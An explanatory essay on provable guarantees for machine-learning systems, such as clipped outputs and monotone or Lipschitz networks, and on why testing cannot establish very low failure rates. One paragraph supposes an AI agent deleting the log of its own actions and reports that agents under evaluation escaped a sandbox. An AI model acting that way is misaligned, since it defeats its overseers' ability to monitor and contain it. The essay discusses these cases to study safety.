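# Mathematical guarantees about learning algorithms that hold whatever the weights or training data

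## What it means for a guarantee not to depend on weights or data

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends partly on instructions people wrote and partly on numbers that an automatic procedure fitted to data. Most of what people know about such a system comes from running it. Engineers give it test cases, count the mistakes and expect roughly the same error rate in use. A smaller body of results consists of theorems about the parts of the system that training doesn't change. These theorems are true before training and remain true after the system is retrained on other data. For example, if the last step of a network replaces every number above 10 with 10, we know without running the network that it never outputs 11.

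Theorems of this sort come from neural-network design, control engineering, learning theory, computability theory and the theory of rational agents. They rely on very different premises, and some of the theorems are much more useful than others.

### The parts of a learning system

Take a hospital that wants software to propose a drug dose from a patient's age, weight and blood values. Call that list of values x. The designers first pick an *architecture*, which is a formula with blanks in it. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, builds up from one of the simplest neural networks:

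f_θ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_mσ(w_m·x + b_m)

Here σ is a fixed function, such as the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each w is a list of numbers, and the formula multiplies each of the patient's values by the matching number in the list, then adds the results. All the a's, b's and w's together are called the *weights*, or fitted parameters, and are written θ. A deep network chains many such steps, and its θ can hold billions of numbers, but the designers still write down the formula beforehand.

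A *learning rule* adjusts the weights θ to lower an objective function, which scores how badly f_θ fits the *data* (say, past patients and the doses that doctors judged right for them). The result is one particular setting of the weights, θ̂. The trained system then operates in its *environment*, which in this example includes new patients, nurses, and an infusion pump. The *mechanism* is everything that the designers fix and training does not change: the architecture, the learning rule, any rule that turns outputs into decisions, and any controller around the whole system.

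*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, observes that instructions essentially determine what a classical algorithm does, while data essentially determine what a learned component does. It concludes that most inputs to a learned component run through the same lines of code, so an inspector learns little from checking that tests have exercised every line (a standard measure in aviation software). How much of a learned component's behavior the code alone still determines is an open question.

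### Deduction, induction and Hume's problem

*Deduction* draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. For example, someone who reads that a program's last step returns the smaller of 10 and some other number can deduce that no output exceeds 10. *Induction* goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone sees 10 wrong doses among 1,000 test patients and expects about 1% among the next thousand.

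The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of the limits of deduction in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748). He argued that deductive reasoning, as in geometry, proves only things whose denial would be a contradiction. A pump that worked yesterday could stick today, since "it implies no contradiction, that the course of nature may change." So deduction alone cannot prove what will happen in the next case. Reasoning from experience can predict it, but only by assuming that the future will resemble the past, and using past experience to support that assumption is circular.

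Philosophers still disagree about how much Hume's argument about induction shows. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys replies from Kant onwards. Kant held that some substantive truths about experience are knowable by reason alone, but an engineer couldn't use his argument to predict whether a valve will stick. The part of Hume's argument that matters for guarantees is the modest claim that logic alone yields no conclusion about what will happen.

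As Henderson points out, a deductive argument can end in a claim about the future if it starts from an empirical premise. A proof about a machine works this way. Suppose we have proved that the software's number never exceeds 10, and that bench tests and the maker's record show that the pump delivers as many milligrams as the number it receives. Together, the theorem and the observation entail that no single dose exceeds 10 mg. Since the theorem is certain, the conclusion about the patient is exactly as doubtful as the observation. Every guarantee about the world has at least one such empirical premise. Hume made the same point about mechanics, where geometry helps an engineer apply a law of motion to the parts of a machine, but the law itself can be learned only from experience.

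Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that deduction applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs running on physical machines, so verification could never be a completely reliable way to guarantee performance. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, accepts this gap but replies that it only refutes someone who thinks a proof makes testing unnecessary. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions have full machine-checked proofs. Its developers still test the code that the proofs assume is correct, the timing, the way the kernel works with outside libraries, and whether the interface is the one they intended. These tests check the premises of the proofs and the *specification*, the formal statement of the property to be proved.

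### What the guarantee ranges over

A *mechanism-level guarantee* is a proved statement that holds for every setting of the weights, or for every data set or data sequence in some stated class. What sets it apart from other proofs about learned systems is a quantifier. Let S be the set of acceptable outputs. Compare:

- for every θ and every x, f_θ(x) lies in S;
- for every x, f_θ̂(x) lies in S.

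The upper line is about the architecture, while the lower line is about one trained network and may fail for another. A guarantee can also range over things other than weights.

| Holds for every… | Form of the statement | Example | What it needs to be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| setting of the weights and every input | for all θ and x, f_θ(x) lies in S | a clipped output stays within its range | that the hardware computes the formula |
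| policy, i.e. rule for choosing actions from observations | whatever action the policy proposes, the system stays in a safe set of states | a safety filter, a simple proved controller that overrides a learned one before harm can follow | an adequate world model, i.e. a formal description of how the environment responds |
| data sequence | total loss is at most that of the best method in a comparison class, plus a known margin | a forecaster that weights other forecasters by their record | bounded losses; nothing about where the data come from |
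| data distribution | for all distributions D, a sample from D misleads with probability at most δ | a measured error rate close to the true one | independent draws from D, in testing and in use |
| agent that performs well | any agent that scores above a threshold on certain tasks has property P | a sufficiently competent agent must encode a model of its environment | that the agent does score that well |

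A guarantee qualifies if its truth is settled before anyone sees any data, and it can be conditional. For example, a safety filter for a drone may rely on a model of the drone that engineers fitted to flight recordings. The theorem is that *if* the model is adequate, no policy can take the drone out of the safe set. The recordings help show whether the model is adequate, but they have no bearing on whether the theorem is true. The guarantee about competent agents qualifies for the same reason, although it assumes a level of performance and doesn't require anyone to know the agent's architecture.

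Henderson describes a guarantee that holds for any data sequence, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz took from learning theory. A forecaster predicts a weighted average of the predictions of finitely many available methods. Each method's weight depends on how far its success rate has exceeded the forecaster's own. In the long run, the forecaster's success rate converges to that of the best available method, whatever the data turn out to be. (The shortfall along the way, measured in loss, is the forecaster's *regret*.) If every available method predicts badly, the forecaster will too, and the theorem will still be true. The theorem is consistent with Hume's argument about induction, which can seem to rule out such guarantees, because it only compares methods with each other and implies nothing about what happens next.

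Some guarantees that pass the test establish that a model must make errors. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, study gene silencing by small RNAs, where many target sites compete for a limited pool of one protein. Adding more of one target draws protein away from the others and weakens their silencing. Many prediction tools score each target in isolation, without the quantity of its competitors as an input. If a tool's inputs stay the same, its prediction cannot change when a competitor's quantity does, however the tool is calibrated. At one end of the range of true values, the prediction must therefore be wrong by at least half the width of that range. Two laboratory titration studies had measured the effect, so the error is real, and no amount of training on those inputs can remove it.

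### A dose that cannot exceed 10 mg

Now the dosing software in full. Let g_θ(x) be any network at all, of any size, that turns a patient's values into a real number. The designers add one operation at the end:

d_θ(x) = min(10, max(0, g_θ(x)))

If the network produces −3, the software outputs 0. If it produces 7, the output is 7, and if it produces 4,000, the output is 10. The output is always between 0 and 10 because it is the smaller of 10 and max(0, g_θ(x)). It can't exceed 10, and it can't be negative because neither of those two values is. The proof assumes nothing about θ, x or the training data, so the result holds for weights that training has fitted well, for random weights, and for weights that an attacker chose.

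The trick is more general than clipping. Ye uses it for functions that must take known values at the start and end of a process. With time t running from 0 to 1 and φ an arbitrary network, the construction is

u(x,t) = (1 − t)f₀(x) + t f₁(x) + t(1 − t)φ(x,t)

The last term vanishes at t = 0 and t = 1, so u exactly equals the prescribed f₀ and f₁ there, and the network is unconstrained in between. Both constructions constrain only the final output, without changing the network inside. *Pinet* (2025) contrasts this with constraining the architecture itself, as in networks whose output is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the input for any appropriate weights. Both approaches give guarantees that hold for a whole family of weights.

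If the software proposes 7 mg for a patient, a doctor can learn nothing from the guarantee except that 7 lies between 0 and 10. Some weights make the network output 7 for everyone, including newborns, and others make it output 0 for everyone. Both systems satisfy the guarantee. A property that holds for all θ cannot distinguish good settings of the weights from bad ones, because every setting satisfies it, so it is no evidence that training went well.

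If the right dose is between 0 and 10 mg, clipping a proposed dose to that range never takes it further from the right dose, and often brings it closer. If the right dose is 12 mg, the software will always be wrong by at least 2 mg for that patient. The 10 mg limit is part of the specification, and it came from pharmacology, which established it by induction. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) uses a more elaborate output layer than the clip. Because a network could satisfy an upper limit by always outputting the same permitted constant, Min and Azizan prove separately that a network with their layer can still approximate any function that obeys the constraints.

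The guarantee covers each output separately, so two doses in an hour can add up to 20 mg. It also assumes that g_θ(x) is a real number, but computer arithmetic has a special value, "not a number", for results such as 0/0, and some ways of coding min and max return that value when given it. Delseny and colleagues warn engineers to check that a property built into the design still holds on the final hardware, which may use 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones.

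### Proof by design and proof after training

Delseny and colleagues name two approaches to proving that a model has a desired property. In *a priori* or *by-design provability*, engineers translate the property into a design constraint. They must then show that any model meeting the constraint has the property and that their model meets the constraint. In *a posteriori provability*, they train a model first and then prove the property for that particular model.

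The second route is to verify the model after training. Suppose an unclipped dosing model has the patient's body weight in kilograms as its only input, and training gives 0.08x + 1. For weights from 0 to 100 kg the largest output is 9, so a verifier can certify that the dose stays below 10. If retraining then gives 0.1x + 1, a 100 kg patient gets 11, and the old certificate no longer applies. For real networks the check is much harder. Reluplex, one of the tools the white paper discusses, uses a constraint solver on the network's arithmetic to either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Abstract interpretation takes whole ranges of inputs and computes, layer by layer, bounds that contain every possible output. It never certifies a false property, but it can fail to certify a true one. For example, if it has recorded only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, it calculates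 that the quantity minus itself could be anything from −1 to 1, although the result is always 0. According to the 2021 white paper, such methods mostly handled small networks, and Min and Azizan wrote in 2024 that the exact verifiers still had not scaled to practical ones.

A proof by design avoids this problem because it does not depend on θ. However, it can establish only properties that someone could specify and build in before training. Verification after training can also establish properties that are false for most settings of the weights, and these are usually what people want to know about a trained system.

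A common but weaker approach is to add a penalty to the objective function for each violation of a constraint. I would not count this as proof by design, because training can still produce a network that violates the constraint if doing so improves the rest of the objective by more than the penalty. The white paper does, however, list such a penalty term, alongside constraints built into the layers, among the ways to keep a network's response smooth. Min and Azizan observe that penalties do not guarantee that constraints hold, especially on inputs far from the training data, and Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, give the same reason for building their constraints into a layer.

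Other bounds are computed from a sample. Suppose the dosing model is fixed and tested on 1,000 patients drawn independently from the population it will serve. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured error rate is off by 5 percentage points or more is at most 2e^(−2 × 1000 × 0.05²), about 1.35%. This holds for every distribution of patients and is known before the test. After measuring an error rate of 2%, a hospital might conclude that the model's true error rate is below 7%, but that conclusion depends on the sample, and another sample could have given another figure. Delseny and colleagues accordingly classify bounds tied to a given training set under a posteriori provability. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) presents two training methods for networks that control randomly disturbed systems. One uses bounds over whole regions of the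 system's states and gives a hard guarantee without any samples. The other uses samples and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Even the hard guarantee applies only to a network trained in the prescribed way, not to every θ.

A curve fitted to past results and extended is the furthest from a theorem. Suppose the dosing model's error rate fell from 8% to 4% to 2% as the hospital twice doubled its training data, and the hospital plans on 1% after the next doubling. That prediction may be sensible, but it rests only on the expectation that the pattern will continue, which is the supposition Hume said could not be proved. If the error rate turns out to be 3%, that expectation is the only premise that could have been wrong.

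## Why passing tests is not enough for rare or unprecedented failures

Suppose the hospital tests its dosing software on 1,000 patients and finds no wrong doses. The true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error can easily not occur in 1,000 cases. Some algebra shows how high the rate could be, and why testing works well for common failures but badly for very rare ones.

### What a clean record shows

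Let p be the chance that the software gets a patient wrong, and suppose that the test patients are independent draws, as before. Each patient passes without an error with probability 1 − p, so all n of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 1,000 trials would include at least one error more than 95% of the time. It doesn't follow that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, since that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Like Hoeffding's inequality, this bound holds for every distribution of patients.

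If a system passes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials to show a rate below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to show a rate below one in a million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that driverless cars would have to go 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. Setting 3/n equal to the 2013 rate gives the same distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12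 years to cover it.

A large fleet can cover that distance. Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if there are no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Less severe crashes are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. Quartz (2026) reports that in 220 million miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. Those routes were all on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND paper, one contributor warns against comparing cars in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones.

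So experience can answer questions about fairly rare failures if the fleet is big enough and people will accept the crashes that happen while the evidence comes in.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need to be much safer than a car. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). They point out that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft built to that standard would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

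Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Take an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, and a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. In their model the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, the formula gives 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. An observer who starts with more confidence can end with more, but most of it was there before the test. For example, in one version of the formula, an observer who wants even odds that the program will run another million hours without failing after a 1,000-hour test must have believed before the test that it had even odds of lasting 999,000 hours.

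*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines the shortcuts that people had proposed. It starts from the fact that software doesn't wear out. For a given input and internal state, a program gives either a right or a wrong answer, and chance enters only through which inputs arrive.

One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after programmers had removed one bug and 0.00077 after they had removed six. Suppose a control program receives 10 inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Its failure probability per input can be no higher than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend in the experiment continued, programmers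 would reach that level by removing 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear, so even a perfectly reliable trend wouldn't help.

Testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be another long run without failures. Retraining a neural network can change many of its outputs at once, so a failure-free record from before the retraining is presumably even weaker evidence about the new network.

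Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one input a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours, although each version fails often enough for engineers to measure. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of the system failing in an hour could be anything from 0 to about 1%.

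Testing can't establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. If their failures were independent, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer, but a 100-year test would most likely produce none in either case. Where failures are frequent enough to study, the evidence is against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers working separately will still make mistakes on the same ones.

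These arguments do not apply to all software. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the one-in-a-billion standard, although few control systems are that slow. Designers can also require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidelines of the time assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers claimed, and 30,000 trials without a failure can support a figure like that. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

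In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubt had shifted to whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

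### When the conditions change, or the system does

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble later use. Suppose the dosing software is always right for adults and wrong for half of all newborns, and one patient in 10,000 is a newborn. Its overall error rate is 0.005%, and a test on 10,000 random patients has about a 61% chance of finding no errors. If it finds none, the hospital correctly concludes that the error rate for this mix of patients is below 0.03%. It then installs the software in a maternity unit where 20% of the patients are newborns, and the error rate rises to 10%, more than 300 times the bound.

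Engineers can often guard against failure in a physical structure by testing it under harsher conditions than they expect it to face. A beam that holds 20 tonnes will normally hold 10. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. It tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable load gets too high, so there may be no conditions that count as harsher. They knew of no method for calculating a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

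With a more capable AI system, the thing under test changes too. Say developers want to know whether an AI agent will delete the log of its own actions. It can do so only if it finds a way to, so

P(deletes the log) = P(finds a way) × P(deletes it, given that it has found a way)

If the tested agent never finds a way to delete the log, even a million clean trials give no information about how often it would delete the log once it found one. A successor that finds a way in half of its runs might delete the log in anywhere from 0% to 50% of them. Tests of a containment system have the same weakness, because they show only that it held against attempts by testers or earlier agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out of a sandbox, the isolated environment the company relied on to contain them.

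Tests on a weaker system can still be good evidence about a stronger one if there is some known connection between the two. AI safety researchers disagree about whether that connection has to come from a mathematical theory.

### Extrapolating with and without theorems

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, told Petillo in an interview that "you cannot reliably extrapolate from empirical research without having an underlying theory." A measured trend may end in a phase transition, where behavior changes suddenly, as when water freezes at 0°C. Developers may also switch to a new algorithm to which the old measurements don't apply. She argues that researchers who only fit trends look just one step ahead and can miss a sudden danger further off. Kosoy also wants experiments, and would like theorists to help choose them, but she thinks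 theory is the more neglected of the two.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued the opposite to her in an online exchange. He said people extrapolate well without theorems, as he does whenever he writes code for a new problem. He also doubted that proofs would cover the failures that matter. His example was resonance, in which small pushes at a bridge's natural frequency build up until the bridge collapses. Before anyone had seen this happen, engineers who tried to prove a bridge safe would have either failed or relied on a false assumption.

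Shah also argued that an imperfect method may be the better choice if a perfect one might not be ready in time. In Shah's example, the task is to say whether 21 coin flips gave more heads or more tails. One machine is easy to build but misreports each flip with probability 1%. Another is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. The imperfect machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying to build the perfect one leads to the right answer only 75% of the time, because half the time it won't be ready and the answer will be a guess. Shah didn't offer this as a realistic model of AI safety, and the result depends on the imperfect machine's errors being small, known and independent.

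Kosoy replied that resonance already appears in the simplest mathematical model of a vibrating object. More importantly, a proof that a bridge stays stable under all forces within certain limits also rules out collapse from resonance, even if the engineer has never heard of it. The engineer has to check that real forces stay within those limits, and can calculate how far they can exceed them before the conclusion fails. This seems to me a good answer for bridges, but it is less convincing where nobody knows how to state realistic limits, which was Shah's worry about complex environments.

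Kosoy joked that she had made a sandwich that morning without building a mathematical theory. Shah asked why that didn't count against her position, since she had coped even though the ingredients can't have been arranged exactly as she had ever seen them before. Shah also asked why she would trust that kind of extrapolation but not informal arguments about AI.

Kosoy answered in a later essay, in which she called herself only marginally confident. She argued that human intuition suits making a sandwich because the task is close to ones humans have always had to do, and because it depends heavily on what people like to eat, which they are good at judging. A cook can also fail many times and try again. Questions about what intelligent agents in general will do are far from everyday experience, and an error may be too harmful to risk even once. Kosoy claims that mathematics lets people reach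 sound conclusions from fewer observations, so it matters most where observations are hard to obtain.

Deep learning is an awkward example for anyone who thinks progress needs theory. Kosoy grants that it succeeded with relatively little theory, and attributes this to how easily and safely software can be developed by trial and error. If she is right, its success is poor evidence about problems where the first error is a disaster. Shah still has a narrower reason for skepticism, which is that a realistic theory is no easier to find when errors are disastrous.

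### Theory about systems that don't exist yet

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) goes further than Kosoy and finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his present work. Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is, meaning roughly a system that pursues goals. Altair wants to understand very powerful agents, which don't exist. He expects them to be deadly by default, so he thinks building one to learn from it wouldn't be worth the risk. Existing AI models don't display the phenomenon that interests him. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. He takes Alan Turing as his example. Turing worked out in 1936 what computers can and can't do, and Altair seriously doubts that he ran any experiments to do so.

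In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter argued that for every mathematical model that predicts a complicated system well, vastly more look just as good but fail, and only testing them against data can tell them apart. The commenter said Altair could test a theory of agency on humans, who are generally intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and on current AI models, which are easy to query. If the theory applies to neither, the commenter saw little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI. The commenter also thought that Turing's subject might be a lucky exception, an intuitive idea that happened to have a neat formal definition. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which critics say concerns energies too extreme for anyone to test.

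Other commenters sided with Altair. One, aysja, listed ideas that began with reasoning from first principles, such as Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, and pointed out that most experiments also lead nowhere. The anonymous commenter answered that those ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them hard and threw out the mistaken ones. Richard Ngo, whom the anonymous commenter had quoted against Altair, wrote that he had since changed his mind and now thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

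Altair's critics fear that his premises will be false for real systems, and he conceded much of this in his replies. He had not used "experiments" to mean all contact with reality, and he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match it. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years he doesn't have one that makes strong claims, so there is nothing to check yet. Cole Wyeth offered one small example of such a prediction. He had expected that language models would, without special training, approximate a certain idealized predictor from learning theory, and a later test apparently confirmed this.

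Mateusz Bagiński, who was sympathetic to Altair, stated what seems to be the crux. Nobody knows whether the theory of agents will turn out like the theory of computation, where people could work out a lot with pen and paper, or like the study of complex systems, where they can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe most of the behavior.

### What theory could supply

In *How theory can help AI safety*, the agent-foundations group Dovetail distinguishes four ways a theory can be useful. The most powerful is *direct calculation*. For example, Newton could compute tides and the paths of projectiles from his laws. Dovetail doesn't really expect agent foundations to make such calculations possible.

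A theory can also be a *proof of concept*, showing that something is possible before anyone can build it. Einstein's E = mc² implied that matter contains an enormous amount of energy, which gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity further. Similarly, Dovetail hopes for a mathematical description of a *corrigible* AI (one that lets people correct it or switch it off) that engineers could then try to build.

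A *disproof of practicality* can save people from trying something hopeless. Chaos theory, combined with observations of the atmosphere, shows how fast errors in a weather forecast grow, which is a strong reason not to attempt a detailed forecast a month ahead. The corresponding question for AI might be how badly things go in the long run if a powerful system has a slightly wrong goal. Many researchers' views about AI risk depend on the answer, but according to Dovetail, no theorem yet supports any particular answer.

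Dovetail mostly expects qualitative descriptions of behavior. Programmers prefer an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the input size to one whose running time grows with the cube, and they don't need to calculate the time in seconds. Similarly, a theorem about agents might show that some bad outcome becomes exponentially less likely as a quantity the designers control increases.

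A calculation using an exponential can establish probabilities too small for any test to confirm. Dovetail illustrates this with a run of heads. The probability that 30 flips of a fair coin all come up heads is 2⁻³⁰, or slightly less than one in a billion. Confirming by testing that the probability is that low would take about 3 billion runs of 30 flips, none of them all heads. The calculation takes one line, provided that the coin is fair and the flips are independent.

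## Properties that hold for every setting of the weights

The clipped dose gets its guarantee from one operation at the end of the network. Designers can also build in constraints on how the output responds to the inputs. Suppose the hospital wants a heavier patient never to get a lower dose than a lighter patient whose other values are the same. The network's architecture can ensure this, but training data can't, because they may be noisy or include nobody above 120 kg.

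### An output that never falls when an input rises

One method allows only weights that are zero or positive and activation functions σ that never fall as their input rises. Designers can keep the weights in that range by letting training adjust a number v, which can take any value, and using v² as the weight.

Each unit in the first layer computes σ(w·x + b). When one input rises and the others stay fixed, w·x + b doesn't fall, because no entry of w is negative. Since σ never decreases, the unit's output doesn't fall either. The same argument applies to each later layer, because none of its inputs has fallen, so the final output doesn't fall. The proof uses only the signs of the weights, so it holds for every v and for patients unlike any in the training data.

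The method rules out many functions that the hospital might need. A popular activation, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs max(0, z). Its graph is flat and then rises, so its slope never decreases. Adding such curves with non-negative weights, or feeding them into another ReLU, gives another curve whose slope never decreases. A ReLU network with non-negative weights therefore cannot represent a dose that rises with body weight up to 80 kg and then levels off, even though that dose never falls. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, count this lack of expressiveness among the main drawbacks of most architectures with built-in monotonicity. Their design allows weights of either sign and guarantees monotonicity by limiting how steep the network can be.

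### A limit on how far the output can move

The size of a change in a list of numbers is here the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. The *norm* of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the size of a change. Each column of the matrix holds the weights that lead out of one input, and the norm equals the largest sum of absolute values in any column. If one input's weights are 0.3 and −0.5, raising that input by 1 changes the next layer by 0.8 in total.

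When the input to a ReLU network changes, the output changes by at most the product of the layers' norms times the change in the input. For example, a network might have three layers with norms 1, 1 and 2, and its input might change by 0.1. The biases b cancel because they are the same before and after. After the first layer's weights, the change is at most 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. ReLU never enlarges a change, so the second layer receives a change of at most 0.1. It also passes on at most 0.1, and the third layer passes on at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A number that bounds the ratio of the output change to the input change is called a *Lipschitz constant*, and here it is 2.

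Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, enforce such a bound by rescaling the weights. The training rule adjusts unrestricted weights, but before the network uses them, the program shrinks any column whose absolute sum exceeds λ^(1/m), where m is the number of layers and λ is the constant the designers want. For three layers and λ = 2, each column's absolute sum can be at most the cube root of 2, or about 1.26.

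The bound applies to the network's score, but a small change in the inputs can still reverse a decision based on that score. Suppose a network with constant 2 sounds an alarm whenever its score is above 0. If the score is 0.5, the inputs must change by at least 0.25 in total before the alarm can switch off, but if the score is 0.001, a change of 0.0005 may be enough. Making the constant smaller doesn't necessarily help. As Kitouni and colleagues point out, dividing any classifier's score by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with constant 1 that makes the same decisions.

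### Combining the two

Let g be a network with Lipschitz constant 1 in this sense. Each of its partial derivatives (the slope of the output as one input changes) then lies between −1 and 1. Define

f(x) = g(x) + x₁ + x₂ + … + x_n

If x₁ rises by h and the other inputs stay fixed, g falls by at most h while the sum rises by exactly h, so f cannot fall. Each slope of f lies between 0 and 2. If the limit on g's change is λh instead of h, the designers add λ times the sum. They can leave out of the sum any input whose increase is allowed to lower f.

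This network can level off, because f is flat in an input wherever g has slope −1 in that input. Measuring changes by the sum of absolute values lets every slope of g reach −1 at the same time. With ordinary straight-line distance, the squares of g's slopes could add up to at most 1. The output f would still never fall, but with two inputs, f's slopes could not both be near zero. If they were equal, each would be at least about 0.29.

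ReLU is a problem here too, because a ReLU network cannot represent |x| under these limits. Kitouni and colleagues instead use an activation that sorts its inputs. For example, two units can receive x/2 and −x/2, which brings the weights out of x to their total limit of 1. Sorting gives −|x|/2 and |x|/2, and subtracting the smaller from the larger gives |x|. With ReLU, the steepest result the two units can produce is |x|/2.

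Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proved in 2019 that sorting networks with a slightly different rescaling rule can approximate every function with the given Lipschitz constant. With that rule, f can approximate every function that never decreases and whose slopes stay below 2λ. Nolte and colleagues had not proved this by 2023 for the column rule described above, though they had not found a function that a deep enough network failed to fit.

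On six public data sets, these networks matched or beat other networks with guaranteed monotonicity, and were often much smaller. One with 37 parameters predicted reoffending with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for another network with 23,112. The tests included only monotone methods, so they don't measure how much accuracy these networks lose compared with unrestricted ones. The researchers also assigned random labels to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and trained a norm-bounded network until it reproduced every label, so the bound still allows very complicated functions.

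The monotonicity proof changes one input at a time, which may be impossible in reality. If a network has both age and year of birth as inputs, a patient's age on a given day can't be higher while the year of birth stays the same. Kitouni and colleagues warn that requiring the output to rise with two inputs that always move in opposite directions gives unwanted results.

### Selecting collisions at CERN

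Kitouni and colleagues developed their design for LHCb, one of the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The detector reads out about 30 million proton collision events a second, or 4 terabytes of data a second. Software called the *trigger* reduces this to 10 gigabytes a second, according to *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023), and the data it discards cannot be recovered.

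The trigger looks for particles that contain a beauty or charm quark, which typically fly about a centimeter before they decay. Very long flights are more common among false signals, such as particles that hit the detector material, so an unrestricted network trained on simulated collisions learned to reject the longest flights. This gave the best average performance on the training data, but physicists particularly want to see these events because undiscovered particles might live longer than known ones. They couldn't include every possible undiscovered particle in the training data, so they required the network's score never to fall as displacement or momentum rises.

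The first-stage trigger network has 4 inputs and 3 layers of 20 units, with λ = 2. It runs 4 times faster than the decision-tree classifier it replaced. In simulations it kept a nearly constant share of particles that lived longer than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and lost a few percent of the wanted particles overall. Kitouni and colleagues expect the true loss to be negligible, because their comparison assumes the simulated training data are perfect. By 2022 LHCb was using the design to select real data.

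The Lipschitz bound is also useful because the detector's calibration drifts during operation. *Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3* (2023) describes it as a strict upper limit on how much detector effects of limited size can change the network's response.

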